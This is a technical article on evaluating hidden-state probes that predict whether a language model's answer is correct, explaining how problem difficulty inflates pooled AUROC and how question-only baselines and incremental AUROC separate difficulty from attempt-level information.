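van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, explain when the within-group value matters most. Doctors usually decide whom to treat from among the patients in their own hospital. A risk model that supports those decisions has to separate high-risk from low-risk patients within a hospital, and ranking patients from one hospital above those from another is of little use. Choosing among several answers to one problem has the same structure.

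Their data also show that grouping doesn't always distort the overall figure. They tested a model that predicted deaths after brain injury among 2,081 patients in 35 European hospitals. The overall C-index was 0.80, and the average within hospitals was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on how they weighted the hospitals. The model used the patient's age, motor response and pupil reactions to make its predictions, but not the hospital. A correctness probe differs because the hidden states it reads contain information about the problem, and problems can range from ones a model always solves to ones it never solves.

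### The ceiling for a predictor that knows only pass rates

The highest pooled AUROC that difficulty alone can produce depends on how much the problems differ in difficulty. We derive this maximum below from the definition of AUROC, assuming there are enough problems that same-problem pairs are negligible.

If two problems have pass rates *p* and *q*, with *p* larger, and each is attempted once, the attempt at the easier problem is right and the other wrong with probability *p*(1 − *q*), and the reverse happens with probability *q*(1 − *p*). The difference is *p* − *q*, which is positive, so a predictor that scores the easier problem higher ranks more of these pairs correctly than incorrectly. This holds for any two problems, so the best available ranking is by pass rate. Bulut notes the same result, assuming that attempts at a problem are independent.

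Now suppose the pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and pick two problems at random. The calculation needs two averages:

- The chance that exactly one of the two attempts is right is 1/2 on average. This is the chance of getting a pair that AUROC can use, so wins and losses together make up 1/2.
- The gap between the two pass rates is 1/3 on average. By the subtraction above, this is the amount by which wins exceed losses.

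Wins must then be 5/12 and losses 1/12. The AUROC is the share of usable pairs that the predictor wins, which is 5/12 divided by 1/2, or 5/6, so the right attempt is at the easier problem in five out of six usable pairs. A predictor using the exact pass rates, and no information about any attempt, would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.83.

The same steps work for any set of pass rates. If *G* is the average gap between the pass rates of two randomly chosen problems, then

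$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{G}{4\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

The table gives the result for some simple cases.

| Pass rates | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 0.5 for every problem | 0.50 |
| 0.4 for half the problems, 0.6 for the rest | 0.60 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 for half the problems, 0.9 for the rest | 0.90 |
| 0.05 for half the problems, 0.95 for the rest | 0.95 |

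A pass-rate predictor could match all the published probe scores that Bulut lists, from 0.79 to 0.95, if the problems vary enough in difficulty. The highest AUROC it can reach rises when a study mixes very easy and very hard problems, as some do to get clear groups, and falls when a study chooses problems that the model solves about half the time.

Medical researchers also know this ceiling, as the highest AUROC a perfectly accurate risk score can reach. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, credits Diamond with the figure of 0.83 for evenly spread risks, and Gail and Pfeiffer with showing that the limit depends on how risk is distributed. In her examples with an average ten-year risk of 10%, the limit is 0.63 when nearly everyone's risk is close to the average, and it rises to 0.76 or even close to 1 when risks are more spread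 out.

van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, confirmed the pattern by simulation. He gave each of 100,000 imaginary people a risk, then drew an outcome for each person with exactly that probability. The true risk, used as a score, had an AUROC of 0.83 when risks were evenly spread. It had only 0.67 when they followed a bell curve around the middle, and 0.93 when most of them were near 0 or 1. So an AUROC of 0.67 can come from a perfect score, and the usual labels of "poor" or "good" mean little without the spread of risks.

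The ceiling limits any predictor that has only the pass rate, but a correctness probe also has access to the attempt, so it could in principle score higher. A pooled AUROC clearly above the ceiling would be evidence that the probe uses information about the attempt. This test is rarely practical because it requires good estimates of the pass rates, and a study with enough attempts to provide them can compare attempts at the same problem directly. Bulut also estimates that pass rates alone achieve between 0.873 and 0.981 on public data, which leaves a probe little room to score higher.

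Estimating the ceiling from too few attempts makes it look higher than it is. If a model solves every problem half the time, the true ceiling is an AUROC of 0.5. But with one attempt at each problem, the observed pass rate is just that attempt's outcome, so ranking by pass rate gives a perfect AUROC. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* also uses the scored run's own outcome to calculate its ceiling, and warns that the result is not a deployable predictor.

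With greedy decoding, a model's attempt at a given problem ends the same way every time. The true pass rate is therefore 0 or 1, and the ceiling on a question-only predictor's AUROC is 1. Nobody has a perfect predictor of which problems a model will solve, but a question-only predictor could in principle match any pooled AUROC from greedy attempts.

### Knowledge of the attempt also raises the pooled score

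A high pooled AUROC can come from detecting errors in the attempt rather than from difficulty. A probe that detects such errors will also do well on pairs from different problems, because an error lowers the wrong attempt's score whichever right attempt it is compared with.

A hypothetical probe flags 80% of wrong attempts and 20% of right ones, on easy and hard problems alike. It contains no information about difficulty. In any pair of one wrong and one right attempt, it flags only the wrong attempt with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two attempts tie with probability 0.32, and ties count as half, which adds 0.16. The AUROC is therefore 0.80 whether the attempts come from the same problem or different ones, so the pooled AUROC is 0.80 for any value of λ, including 0.

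A perfect pass-rate predictor has a pooled AUROC of 0.83 on problems with evenly spread pass rates, and this alarm has 0.80. In a typical study, sampling error would make those two results indistinguishable, although the within-problem AUROCs would be 0.50 for the predictor and 0.80 for the alarm. The pooled figure could therefore reflect difficulty, knowledge of the attempt, or any mixture of the two, so it is not enough on its own to justify accepting or dismissing a probe.

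A good detector can also have a low pooled AUROC. In Zhou and colleagues' two-problem example, a probe might give higher scores on the hard problem for some irrelevant reason. Say it gives right attempts 0.4 and the wrong one 0.3 at the easy problem, and the right attempt 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.8 at the hard problem. Its within-problem AUROC is 1, because right attempts always score higher than wrong ones at the same problem. But right attempts at the easy problem score lower than wrong attempts at the hard problem in all 81 such pairs, so its pooled AUROC is 0.19. The score that reflected only difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.90 on the same attempts. Someone choosing between the two by pooled AUROC would therefore pick the difficulty score, which can't distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

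This is related to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) gives this as its reason for not using pooled AUROC as a headline result. The paper evaluates confidence scores on four parts of a benchmark and warns that pooling the parts can reverse the order of two methods, so it reports the average of the four separate AUROCs instead. Averaging removes the effect of differences in difficulty between the parts, but each part still pools many problems, so difficulty can still raise the AUROC within a part.

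*Confidence Comes from Experience* provides evidence that difficulty and knowledge of the attempt can both contribute to one result. It rated each question's difficulty using three other models. Over all attempts, its best confidence score beat the model's stated confidence by an average of 0.08 in AUROC. Among attempts at questions with the same difficulty rating, the lead shrank to 0.05. Difficulty for other models therefore seems to explain less than half of the improvement.

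## Building a baseline that never sees the attempt

Comparing a probe with a question-only baseline is more informative when the baseline is better. Such baselines range from counting the words in a problem to having the model attempt it 255 more times.

### Partial-input baselines in earlier research

Researchers in two other fields had the same problem first. In textual inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simple classifier could correctly label about 67% of the examples in SNLI, a standard dataset, from the hypothesis alone. Guessing gets about a third right. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use words like "nobody" when they needed a contradiction, so the wording revealed the label. Poliak and colleagues tested ten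 datasets in the same year and called the control a hypothesis-only baseline, a name that remained in use.

In visual question answering, a system answers a question about a picture. Goyal and colleagues reported in 2017 that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87% on a leading dataset, without using the picture. To fix this, they found a second, similar picture for each question, with a different answer. A system that ignores the picture gives the same answer to both, so it gets at most one right. Comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem relies on the same idea.

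A high score from a partial-input baseline shows that the full system could have scored well without the premise or the picture, but not that it ignored them. A low score proves less, since a better classifier might have found a shortcut that this one missed.

For correctness probes, the options run roughly from weakest to strongest as follows.

| Baseline | What it captures | What it misses | What it costs |
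|---|---|---|---|
| Text counts, topic, rated difficulty | Broad differences between kinds of problem | Most of the wording, and what this model in particular finds hard | Almost nothing, if the dataset includes ratings |
| Text classifier, or an embedding from another model | Wording, subject and question format | Whether the target model can handle this particular problem | Marked attempts at many problems |
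| Target model's hidden state at the last prompt token | What the model has computed about the problem before answering | Anything the chosen classifier cannot decode | Access to the weights and one pass per problem |
| Pass rate of the other attempts | Nearly everything that stays the same between attempts | The reason a problem is hard | Several marked attempts at every problem |

### Counts, topics and ratings

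Bulut tested a simple baseline on problems from the MATH benchmark. Its inputs were the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, counts of characters, words, numbers, operators and equations, and which of two small models was making the attempt. On held-out problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 for predicting whether a long attempt would succeed, and 0.88 for predicting whether the model could reliably solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens. Both figures are within the range of published probe scores.

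But they come from only 33 and 25 combinations of model and problem. The baseline ranked the outcomes of one model, Gemma-4, perfectly, but reached only 0.69 to 0.73 for the other, Ministral-3. Dropping the difficulty level raised the score of 0.83 to 0.91. Including the difficulty level is very unlikely to have hurt the baseline, so the increase mostly shows how much a score from 33 cases can vary.

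Kirin first compared a probe on 48 tokens of reasoning with the probabilities the model had assigned to those tokens. The probe reached 0.758 and the token probabilities 0.515. This comparison could not test the difficulty explanation, because token probabilities describe the attempt and leave out the problem. The baseline reported earlier, which uses proof depth and prompt length, reached 0.686 and closes most of the gap.

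For a second set of puzzles, Kirin fixed the baseline's six features in advance: prompt length, proof depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which answer option was correct. Nobody knows the correct option for a new puzzle, but Kirin included it because the hidden states turned out to reveal it. If the model does better on puzzles whose answer is "True" than on those whose answer is "Unknown", a probe could exploit that difference without detecting any mistake. A baseline used as a control may include information that a working predictor could never have, as long as none of it comes from the attempt.

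### When the date gives the answer away

A language model will usually fail on questions about events after its training cutoff, the date its training text ends. Many test sets combine these questions with easy ones about earlier events. The labels "right" and "before the cutoff" then nearly coincide, so a probe can score well by recognising a year.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a set of 784 questions called ConfabQA to separate the two. It covers well-known facts, recent events and obscure facts from before the model's training cutoff. The 153 obscure questions include who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62.2% of the well-known questions correctly, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of the recent ones. Classifiers that used only the question text identified the recent questions with 94% to 95% accuracy,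 because nearly all of those questions mention a year.

Kazei compared a probe on the last prompt token with four baselines, each fitted to the same outcomes. The table shows accuracy, not AUROC, so the starting point is the accuracy from always predicting the most common outcome.

| Predictor | All 784 questions | 296 from before the cutoff | 153 obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common outcome | 70.0% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
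| Words in the question (TF-IDF) | 76.7% | 79.7% | 75.2% |
| Length, year, capitals and similar counts | 77.3% | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| The same counts plus subject area | 77.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| The same, plus the annotator's expected difficulty | 80.0% | 81.8% | 81.1% |
| Probe on hidden states | 82.4% | 84.8% | 80.5% |

On the questions from before the cutoff, the probe scores 32 points higher than always predicting the most common outcome. It beats the best baseline by only 3 points, which is less than the variation between test folds. On the obscure questions, it does slightly worse than simple counts.

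The middle column also shows that removing one shortcut leaves others in place. No question there concerns a recent event, yet the text still predicts the outcome well, partly because Qwen's accuracy varies by subject. Qwen answered 77% of the questions correctly in history and 62% in culture, but only 29% in science and 27% in cinema. Predicting success for every history and culture question and failure for the rest would be right 71% of the time.

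Kazei had not systematically checked ConfabQA's reference answers, and an automated audit flagged dozens of wrong or ambiguous ones among the recent questions. Many questions also share a template, and the cross-validation did not group them by template, so near-copies could appear in both the training and test sets. That can inflate a text baseline's score as easily as a probe's, so a fair comparison needs the same template-grouped split for both.

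The probe's lead over text baselines varied widely between models. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the strongest text baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 percentage points, while one on Qwen3-1.7B led by 4.4 and 9.6. Excluding Llama's many refusals, which might have made its failures easy to predict, reduced the probe's leads only to 20.8 and 17.7. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, since a probe on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model led by only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it would get wrong, but the study did not test this.

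A question-only baseline does not always match the probe. It is unclear how much of the probe's lead on Llama would remain with a better baseline. Kazei's baselines use the words of a question but have no measure of how famous its subject is, and Kazei expects them to understate what a general text classifier could extract.

### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Listing shortcuts by hand is slow, and some will escape notice. Seo and colleagues propose to measure their combined effect without identifying them. Their Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE, is the score of a predictor that reads the question through a different and much smaller model. The procedure has four steps:

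1. Put a set of factual questions to the target model, here LLaMA-3-8B, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Convert each question into a vector with sBERT, a sentence-embedding model of 22.7 million parameters.
3. Train a classifier to predict the target model's right and wrong answers from those vectors.
4. Score the classifier on held-out questions. Its accuracy or AUROC is the AQE.

No information from inside LLaMA enters the vectors. The classifier learns about LLaMA only through the record of which training questions it got right.

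The AQE, measured in AUROC, was 0.826 on ParaRel, which has simple factual prompts, and 0.667 on Mintaka, which has more complex questions. Four other datasets fell between 0.68 and 0.70. A probe on LLaMA's hidden states reached 0.888 on ParaRel, only 0.062 higher than a small model without access to those states.

ParaRel's value is high partly because LLaMA's accuracy varied greatly by domain and was often close to 0 or 1, so a classifier can often predict whether an answer was right by recognising the domain. Incomplete answer keys make this worse. For a prompt about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, the key accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. Because of such gaps in the key, a classifier can learn that answers to questions about a person's field tend to be marked wrong. Mintaka avoids much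 of this by adding details to a question until only one answer fits.

Question format is another shortcut. In Mintaka, LLaMA answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and 40% of the numerical ones.

Seo and colleagues restricted the datasets to weaken these shortcuts. Excluding yes-or-no and numerical questions lowered Mintaka's AQE from 0.667 to 0.641, and also testing on domains absent from training lowered it to 0.616. On ParaRel, testing on unseen domains alone lowered the AQE from 0.826 to 0.576, and from 0.860 to 0.533 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA. The probe's score on the 8-billion-parameter model also fell, from 0.888 to 0.703, which means much of the original score depended on familiar domains.

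The probe's lead over the small model on ParaRel doubled, from 0.062 to 0.128. Seo and colleagues take this to mean that the probe relies more on information about the model being probed once the shortcuts are gone. But some of the wider gap could come from differences in question difficulty that LLaMA's hidden states still help to predict and sBERT's vectors no longer do. Testing on unseen domains stops the classifier from reusing what it learned about particular domains, but it doesn't make the new questions equally hard. An AQE near 0.5 shows only that this small model found no transferable shortcut, and the questions may still contain one.

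### What the small model is assumed not to know

AQE assumes that sBERT encodes simple properties of a question about as well as LLaMA does, but that the information sBERT encodes about the answers is unrelated to what LLaMA encodes about them. The first part of this assumption can fail because sBERT is small. It may easily represent that a question is about history but be unable to represent how many steps a calculation takes. The AQE would then be too low, and the probe would get credit for detecting how difficult the question is.

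The second half can fail because sBERT and LLaMA both learned from human writing. Names that appear often there will probably be familiar to both models, so sBERT's vector for a question about Abraham Lincoln might differ from its vector for one about an obscure senator in a way that predicts LLaMA's success. This isn't an error if "question-side" information includes public facts such as a name's fame, since the baseline should then include them. But if familiarity counts as part of the model's self-knowledge, the AQE takes away too much.

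Ashuach and colleagues explicitly divide a hidden state into a public part, which any model could derive from the question, and a private part, such as whether the model retrieved the fact. Under that definition, the natural baseline is the hidden state of a peer, another model of similar size. A peer can represent more of the question than sBERT can, so it is a harder test. It also shares more knowledge with the target, which makes the "no shared knowledge" assumption less plausible, so researchers who use a peer need the separate check on problems where the two models' outcomes differ.

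Seo and colleagues used only datasets that test recall of facts, and they warn against extending their results to multi-step reasoning. Their 0.826 is therefore not an estimate of what question text can predict in mathematics.

### The target model's state at the last prompt token

A pre-generation probe can serve as the baseline for a probe that reads the trace. Kazei argues for placing it at the last token of the prompt because the hidden state there can draw on the whole prompt, is close to the computation that picks the first answer token, and contains nothing from the answer.

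Bulut acknowledges that this would have been a stronger baseline than text counts. In Kirin's second set of puzzles, adding the end-of-prompt state to the token probabilities and the six facts raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.681 to 0.709. The gain is modest, perhaps because the puzzles come from a generator and the six facts already capture most of their difficulty. The hidden state might add more on problems written by people.

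The method needs access to the model's weights and enough training data to fit a classifier on vectors with thousands of numbers. With few problems, such a classifier can overfit and score below one that uses only a handful of counts, as the probe did on ConfabQA's obscure questions. Researchers should also run the simpler baselines and compare the probe with the best baseline.

### The pass rate of the other attempts

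If researchers have several attempts at each problem, they can skip the text and the hidden states and simply look at how the other attempts ended. To score attempt *j* at a problem with *k* attempts, the leave-one-out pass rate averages the other outcomes, where *Y* is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\hat d_j = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i \neq j} Y_i.$$

Bulut calls this a trace-blind difficulty proxy because it uses neither the trace nor the problem text. On 192,315 attempts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 mathematics problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.873 (95% interval 0.870 to 0.876). For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the "pass rate" was either 0 or 1.

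The effect also appears outside mathematics. GPQA-diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and a public dataset has 256 attempts by Llama-3.3-70B at each of 64 of them. On these questions the proxy reached 0.917 (interval 0.875 to 0.938), even though lucky guesses among four options should make outcomes harder to predict. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, where each score averaged 255 other attempts, it reached 0.981.

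The leave-one-out pass rate captures anything that makes attempts at a problem turn out alike, including factors other than difficulty, such as grading errors. If the reference answer is wrong, or the checking program cannot parse a certain kind of answer, correct attempts are marked wrong and the problem looks impossible. Bulut's result for DeepSeek-R1 depends on the correctness marks supplied with the dataset, so part of the 0.873 may reflect such errors. Capturing these errors is an advantage in a control for a probe, because a probe can learn them too.

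A pass rate also depends on the set-up used to measure it. Bulut tested models on problems of intermediate difficulty while raising the token limit. The share that Ministral-3 could reliably solve rose from 0% at 1,024 tokens to 79% at 8,192, while Gemma-4's share stayed between 10% and 12%. A pass rate measured under one token limit can therefore be a poor baseline for attempts made under another. The sampling settings and the prompt should match as well.

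### How much one other attempt can predict

A single binary observation can reach an AUROC of 0.873 because most of the variation in outcomes lies between problems. The AUROC can be converted into an estimate of how much of the variation does. Bulut does not make this conversion, but it follows from the same assumption, that attempts at a problem are independent once its pass rate is fixed.

Let *p* be a problem's pass rate, *p̄* the average over all problems, and E an average over problems. With two attempts per problem, the score of one attempt is the outcome of the other. The chance that this score is 1 depends on how the scored attempt ended:

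$$P(\text{score}=1 \mid \text{right}) = \frac{E[p^2]}{\bar p}, \qquad P(\text{score}=1 \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{1-\bar p}.$$

Because the score is only ever 0 or 1, the AUROC is one half plus half the difference between these two chances. The difference simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)} = \text{ICC}.$$

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between problems. The denominator is the total variance of a right-or-wrong outcome, and the numerator is the part that comes from differences in pass rate. So, if there are enough problems to ignore same-problem pairs,

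$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{ICC}}{2}.$$

An AUROC of 0.873 then gives an ICC of about 0.75, meaning that roughly three quarters of the variance in whether DeepSeek-R1 was marked right lies between problems. Two attempts at the same problem would therefore get different marks at most about one time in eight. The ICC is approximate because 8% of the problems had more than one other attempt, which makes their scores slightly more informative.

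A single other attempt is still a crude measure, and the exact pass rate would predict better. For pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same kind of calculation gives an AUROC of 5/6 − 1/(3*k*) for *k* attempts per problem:

| Attempts per problem | AUROC of the leave-one-out pass rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.79 |
| Exact pass rate known | 0.83 |

With only two or four attempts per problem, a leave-one-out pass rate is a noisy measure of difficulty, so it will understate how well difficulty alone predicts correctness. If a probe beats a pass rate based on one other attempt, the probe may only be measuring difficulty with less noise.

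### Avoiding the reversal within a problem

As the earlier example with ten attempts showed, leaving each attempt out of its own average ranks every wrong attempt above every right one at the same problem, so the within-problem AUROC is 0. Researchers can avoid this reversal by estimating the pass rate from separate attempts. With eight attempts per problem, they could use four for the estimate and evaluate both the probe and the baseline on the other four. The baseline then has one fixed score per problem and a within-problem AUROC of 0.5, although the estimated pass rate is noisier. The reversal has little effect on the pooled AUROC when there are many problems, because few of the pairs it compares come from the same problem. Even with GPQA's 64 questions, it lowers the pooled AUROC by less than 0.01.

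### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

A baseline is too weak if it leaves out something about the problem that the probe can easily read. The extreme case is a baseline that always predicts the most common outcome, as the 32-point lead on ConfabQA showed. Unequal effort between the probe and the baseline is harder to spot. If researchers try every layer for the probe but only one untuned setting for the baseline, the probe has more chances to do well by luck. Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the probe and the best of four baselines, and warns that leads of a couple of points could come from that imbalance alone.

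A baseline can also be too strong because its inputs contain the answer. When Kazei trained predictors to tell whether a question concerned events after the cutoff, the annotator's category was the label itself, so the baseline using it scored 100%, and Kazei left that baseline out of the comparison. The answer leaks in less obviously if researchers compute a problem's pass rate from all its attempts, including the one they are scoring.

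The end-of-prompt state is harder to use as a baseline, because it may hold the self-knowledge that a study is looking for. In Kazei's results on refusals, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B's last prompt token distinguished refusals from false answers with 89.4% accuracy, against 82.0% for the best text baseline. The direction it used corresponded to the word "as", which begins Qwen's standard refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff". Pushing the hidden state by about its own length along a version of that direction fitted to recent questions made 29 of 30 formerly wrong answers open like refusals, although only nine ended up as refusals. So the end-of-prompt state carries information about how the model is about to respond, as well as about the question.

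Whether the end-of-prompt state is a fair baseline depends on the claim. To show that a probe detects an attempt going wrong, a paper should use the strongest baseline available, including that state, because all the information in it was there before the attempt began. If the claim is instead that a model can tell in advance what it knows, the state should not be subtracted, since that could remove the effect under study. The fair comparison for that claim is with the question text or another model's hidden states. The pass rate of other attempts is not a valid baseline for it, because that rate measures what the probe is meant to predict.

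## Measuring what hidden states add to the baseline

The incremental AUROC is the gain in AUROC over the baseline alone when one classifier is given both the baseline's features and the hidden states. Measuring this gain is a better test than checking whether the probe scores higher than a good baseline. It doesn't require two attempts at the same problem, so it is the main test available to a study that made only one attempt at each problem.

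### Fitting the baseline twice

The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the problems into groups, called folds, and keep all attempts at a problem in the same fold.
2. Set one fold aside. On the rest, train one classifier on the baseline features and a second on the same features plus the hidden states.
3. Score the attempts in the remaining fold with both classifiers, then repeat until every fold has had its turn.
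4. Compute the AUROC of each set of scores over the same attempts, and subtract.

With *B* for the baseline features and *H* for the hidden states, the result is

$$\Delta\text{AUROC} = \text{AUROC}(B+H) - \text{AUROC}(B).$$

A single held-out test set can replace the rotating folds, as long as both classifiers use it.

The increase also needs a confidence interval, which usually comes from a bootstrap. Researchers randomly draw as many problems as the test data contains, allowing repeats. They keep every attempt at each problem drawn and recompute the increase on this sample. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing attempts instead of problems would make the interval too narrow, because attempts at the same problem tend to have the same outcome. Both AUROCs should come from the same sample, so that the effect of unusually easy or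 hard problems mostly cancels out.

This interval covers the variation from which problems are in the test data. The trained classifiers stay fixed across draws, so the interval leaves out the variation from training them on different problems.

If adding hidden states to the baseline improves prediction, they contain useful information that the baseline lacks. That information may be about the attempt, but it may also be a better measure of the problem's difficulty. How much the improvement shows about the attempt therefore depends on how fully the baseline accounts for the problem itself.

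### Why subtracting two separate scores misleads

Many studies report the probe's AUROC and the baseline's AUROC side by side and leave the reader to subtract. The result can be badly wrong. Take the hypothetical alarm described earlier, which flags 80% of wrong attempts and 20% of right ones, on easy and hard problems alike. Suppose that half the problems have a pass rate of 0.1 and half a pass rate of 0.9, and that the baseline is the exact pass rate. Counting pairs gives these results:

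| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pass rate alone | 0.90 |
| Alarm alone | 0.80 |
| Pass rate and alarm together | 0.95 |

Adding the alarm to the pass rate raises the AUROC by 0.05, because the alarm separates right from wrong attempts among problems of equal difficulty, which the pass rate can't do. Subtracting the first row from the second gives −0.10, which doesn't reflect this gain.

The gap between the two calculations has a simple form:

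$$\big[\text{AUROC}(B+H)-\text{AUROC}(B)\big]-\big[\text{AUROC}(H)-\text{AUROC}(B)\big]=\text{AUROC}(B+H)-\text{AUROC}(H).$$

The right-hand side is the amount that the baseline adds to the hidden states. Subtraction therefore understates what the hidden states add to the baseline by this amount, so it is correct only when the amount is zero.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, met the same difficulty in research on grammar. Researchers would train a probe to predict a word's part of speech from a network's hidden states, then subtract the score of a probe that used only the word itself. If the hidden states recorded the part of speech only for ambiguous words, which are fairly rare, a probe on them would score below the word-only baseline, even though the states would hold exactly the information the baseline lacks.

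Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline joined with the hidden states and another on the baseline joined with zeros in place of the hidden states. The result is the difference between the two probes' scores. Incremental AUROC follows the same design.

Hewitt and colleagues connect the method to a theory of usable information. Let 𝒱 be a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and let *Y* be the label, here right or wrong. Write *H*𝒱(*Y* | *B*) for the lowest average log loss that any classifier in the family can reach from *B*, where log loss is a penalty that grows as the classifier gives the true label less probability. The information that hidden states *h* add is then

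$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, h).$$

The type of classifier matters because a language model computes its hidden states from text. A predictor with unlimited computing power could use the problem and the trace to work out anything the hidden states reveal, so the hidden states would add nothing to a baseline that had the full text. They can still add a great deal for a linear classifier, because the model has already put the information into a form that such a classifier can use. A study that reports an increase should therefore name both the baseline's features and the type of classifier.

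The choice of method can also change a study's conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues tested two successive layers of ELMo, a 2018 language model. With simple subtraction, information about part of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. About half of the apparent loss was information about the word itself, which the baseline already contained.

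AUROC is less sensitive than log loss here because it depends only on the order of the scores. Hidden states can therefore improve the predicted probabilities without raising AUROC.

### Results from a looped model

Kirin's puzzle study shows how strongly the increase depends on the baseline. The model is "looped", meaning it runs its layers four times on every token. The probe reads the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The test excludes attempts that state an answer within those 48 tokens.

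On the first set of puzzles, hidden states added 0.243 to a baseline of token probabilities. When Kirin added prompt length and proof depth to that baseline, the increase fell to 0.073, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.162. Kirin ran this check after the main result was known, so it generated 1,164 new puzzles at the two deepest proof levels and settled the analysis before seeing any of them. The table also includes two later tests, one that read 32 tokens of reasoning from a sibling of the first model and one that read 96 tokens on GSM8K.

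| Data and baseline | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First puzzles, token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| New puzzles, token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| New puzzles, with six facts about the puzzle | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| The same, with the end-of-prompt state | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |
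| New puzzles, sibling model, with puzzle facts | 0.689 | 0.653 | 0.709 | 0.021 (−0.034 to 0.076) |
| GSM8K, with problem length and solution steps | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) |

In the third row, the probe scores 0.683 and the baseline 0.681, but the combined classifier reaches 0.734. The hidden states therefore add 0.053 to the baseline, and the baseline adds 0.051 to the hidden states. The two predictors are about equally good but carry partly different information, which the 0.002 difference between their separate scores doesn't show. On the sibling model, the probe scores 0.036 below the baseline, yet the combined score is higher than the baseline's.

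The evidence for the 0.053 increase is thin. Only 59 of the 735 test attempts are wrong, and the interval includes zero. Kirin's plan classifies this result as unresolved. A cruder rule in the same plan allowed only two verdicts and gave "mostly difficulty". Kirin rightly declines to say what share of the probe's information is difficulty, because the size of an increase depends on how much the two predictors overlap and can't be read as a percentage of either one.

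The fourth row comes closer to supporting a claim about the attempt, because its baseline includes the end-of-prompt state. The remaining increase of 0.049 should come from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, unless the classifier failed to extract everything relevant from the end-of-prompt state.

The early reasoning probably contains some information about success across puzzles, but much of it seems to be visible in the text. Kirin trained a word-based classifier on the prompt and the same 48 tokens, and gave both the classifier and the probe the facts about the puzzle. The hidden states then added only 0.014, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.050. DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same text, reached 0.701 by itself, against the probe's 0.683. The study's stronger evidence about individual attempts comes from comparing attempts at the same puzzle.

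### Subtraction as a measure of self-awareness

The same problem affects how Seo and colleagues measure self-awareness. They subtract the score of sBERT, a small text model, from the score of the probe on LLaMA, which leaves 0.062 on ParaRel.

This figure equals the incremental AUROC only if sBERT's vectors would add nothing to the probe. They might well add something, because the probe learns from a limited number of questions and may miss a distinction between topics that sBERT's vectors make easy to draw. In that case, 0.062 understates what LLaMA's hidden states contribute. With a weaker probe, the remainder could be negative, which would make no sense as an amount of self-awareness.

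A conditional version would compare a classifier trained on both sBERT's vectors and LLaMA's hidden states with one trained on sBERT's vectors alone. The difference in their scores would measure how much the hidden states add to the baseline, but it would still include any advantage LLaMA has over sBERT in representing the question.

### A probe against eleven features of the trace

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They collected 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe is a small transformer that reads hidden states from successive steps of the trace. They compared it with boosted decision trees that use eleven features of the trace's text, including the number of sentences, how often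 they check or retract earlier work, and where the final answer appears.

| | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Eleven text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe's lead | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Increase from adding the probe's score to the text features | 0.037 | 0.041 |

With around 120,000 held-out attempts per model, the intervals are very narrow. The lead on the smaller model is between 0.032 and 0.039, so it is real. But Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand that a probe must lead by at least 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and neither model's lead is that large. Kirin's estimate is just above 0.05, but it is too uncertain to rule out zero.

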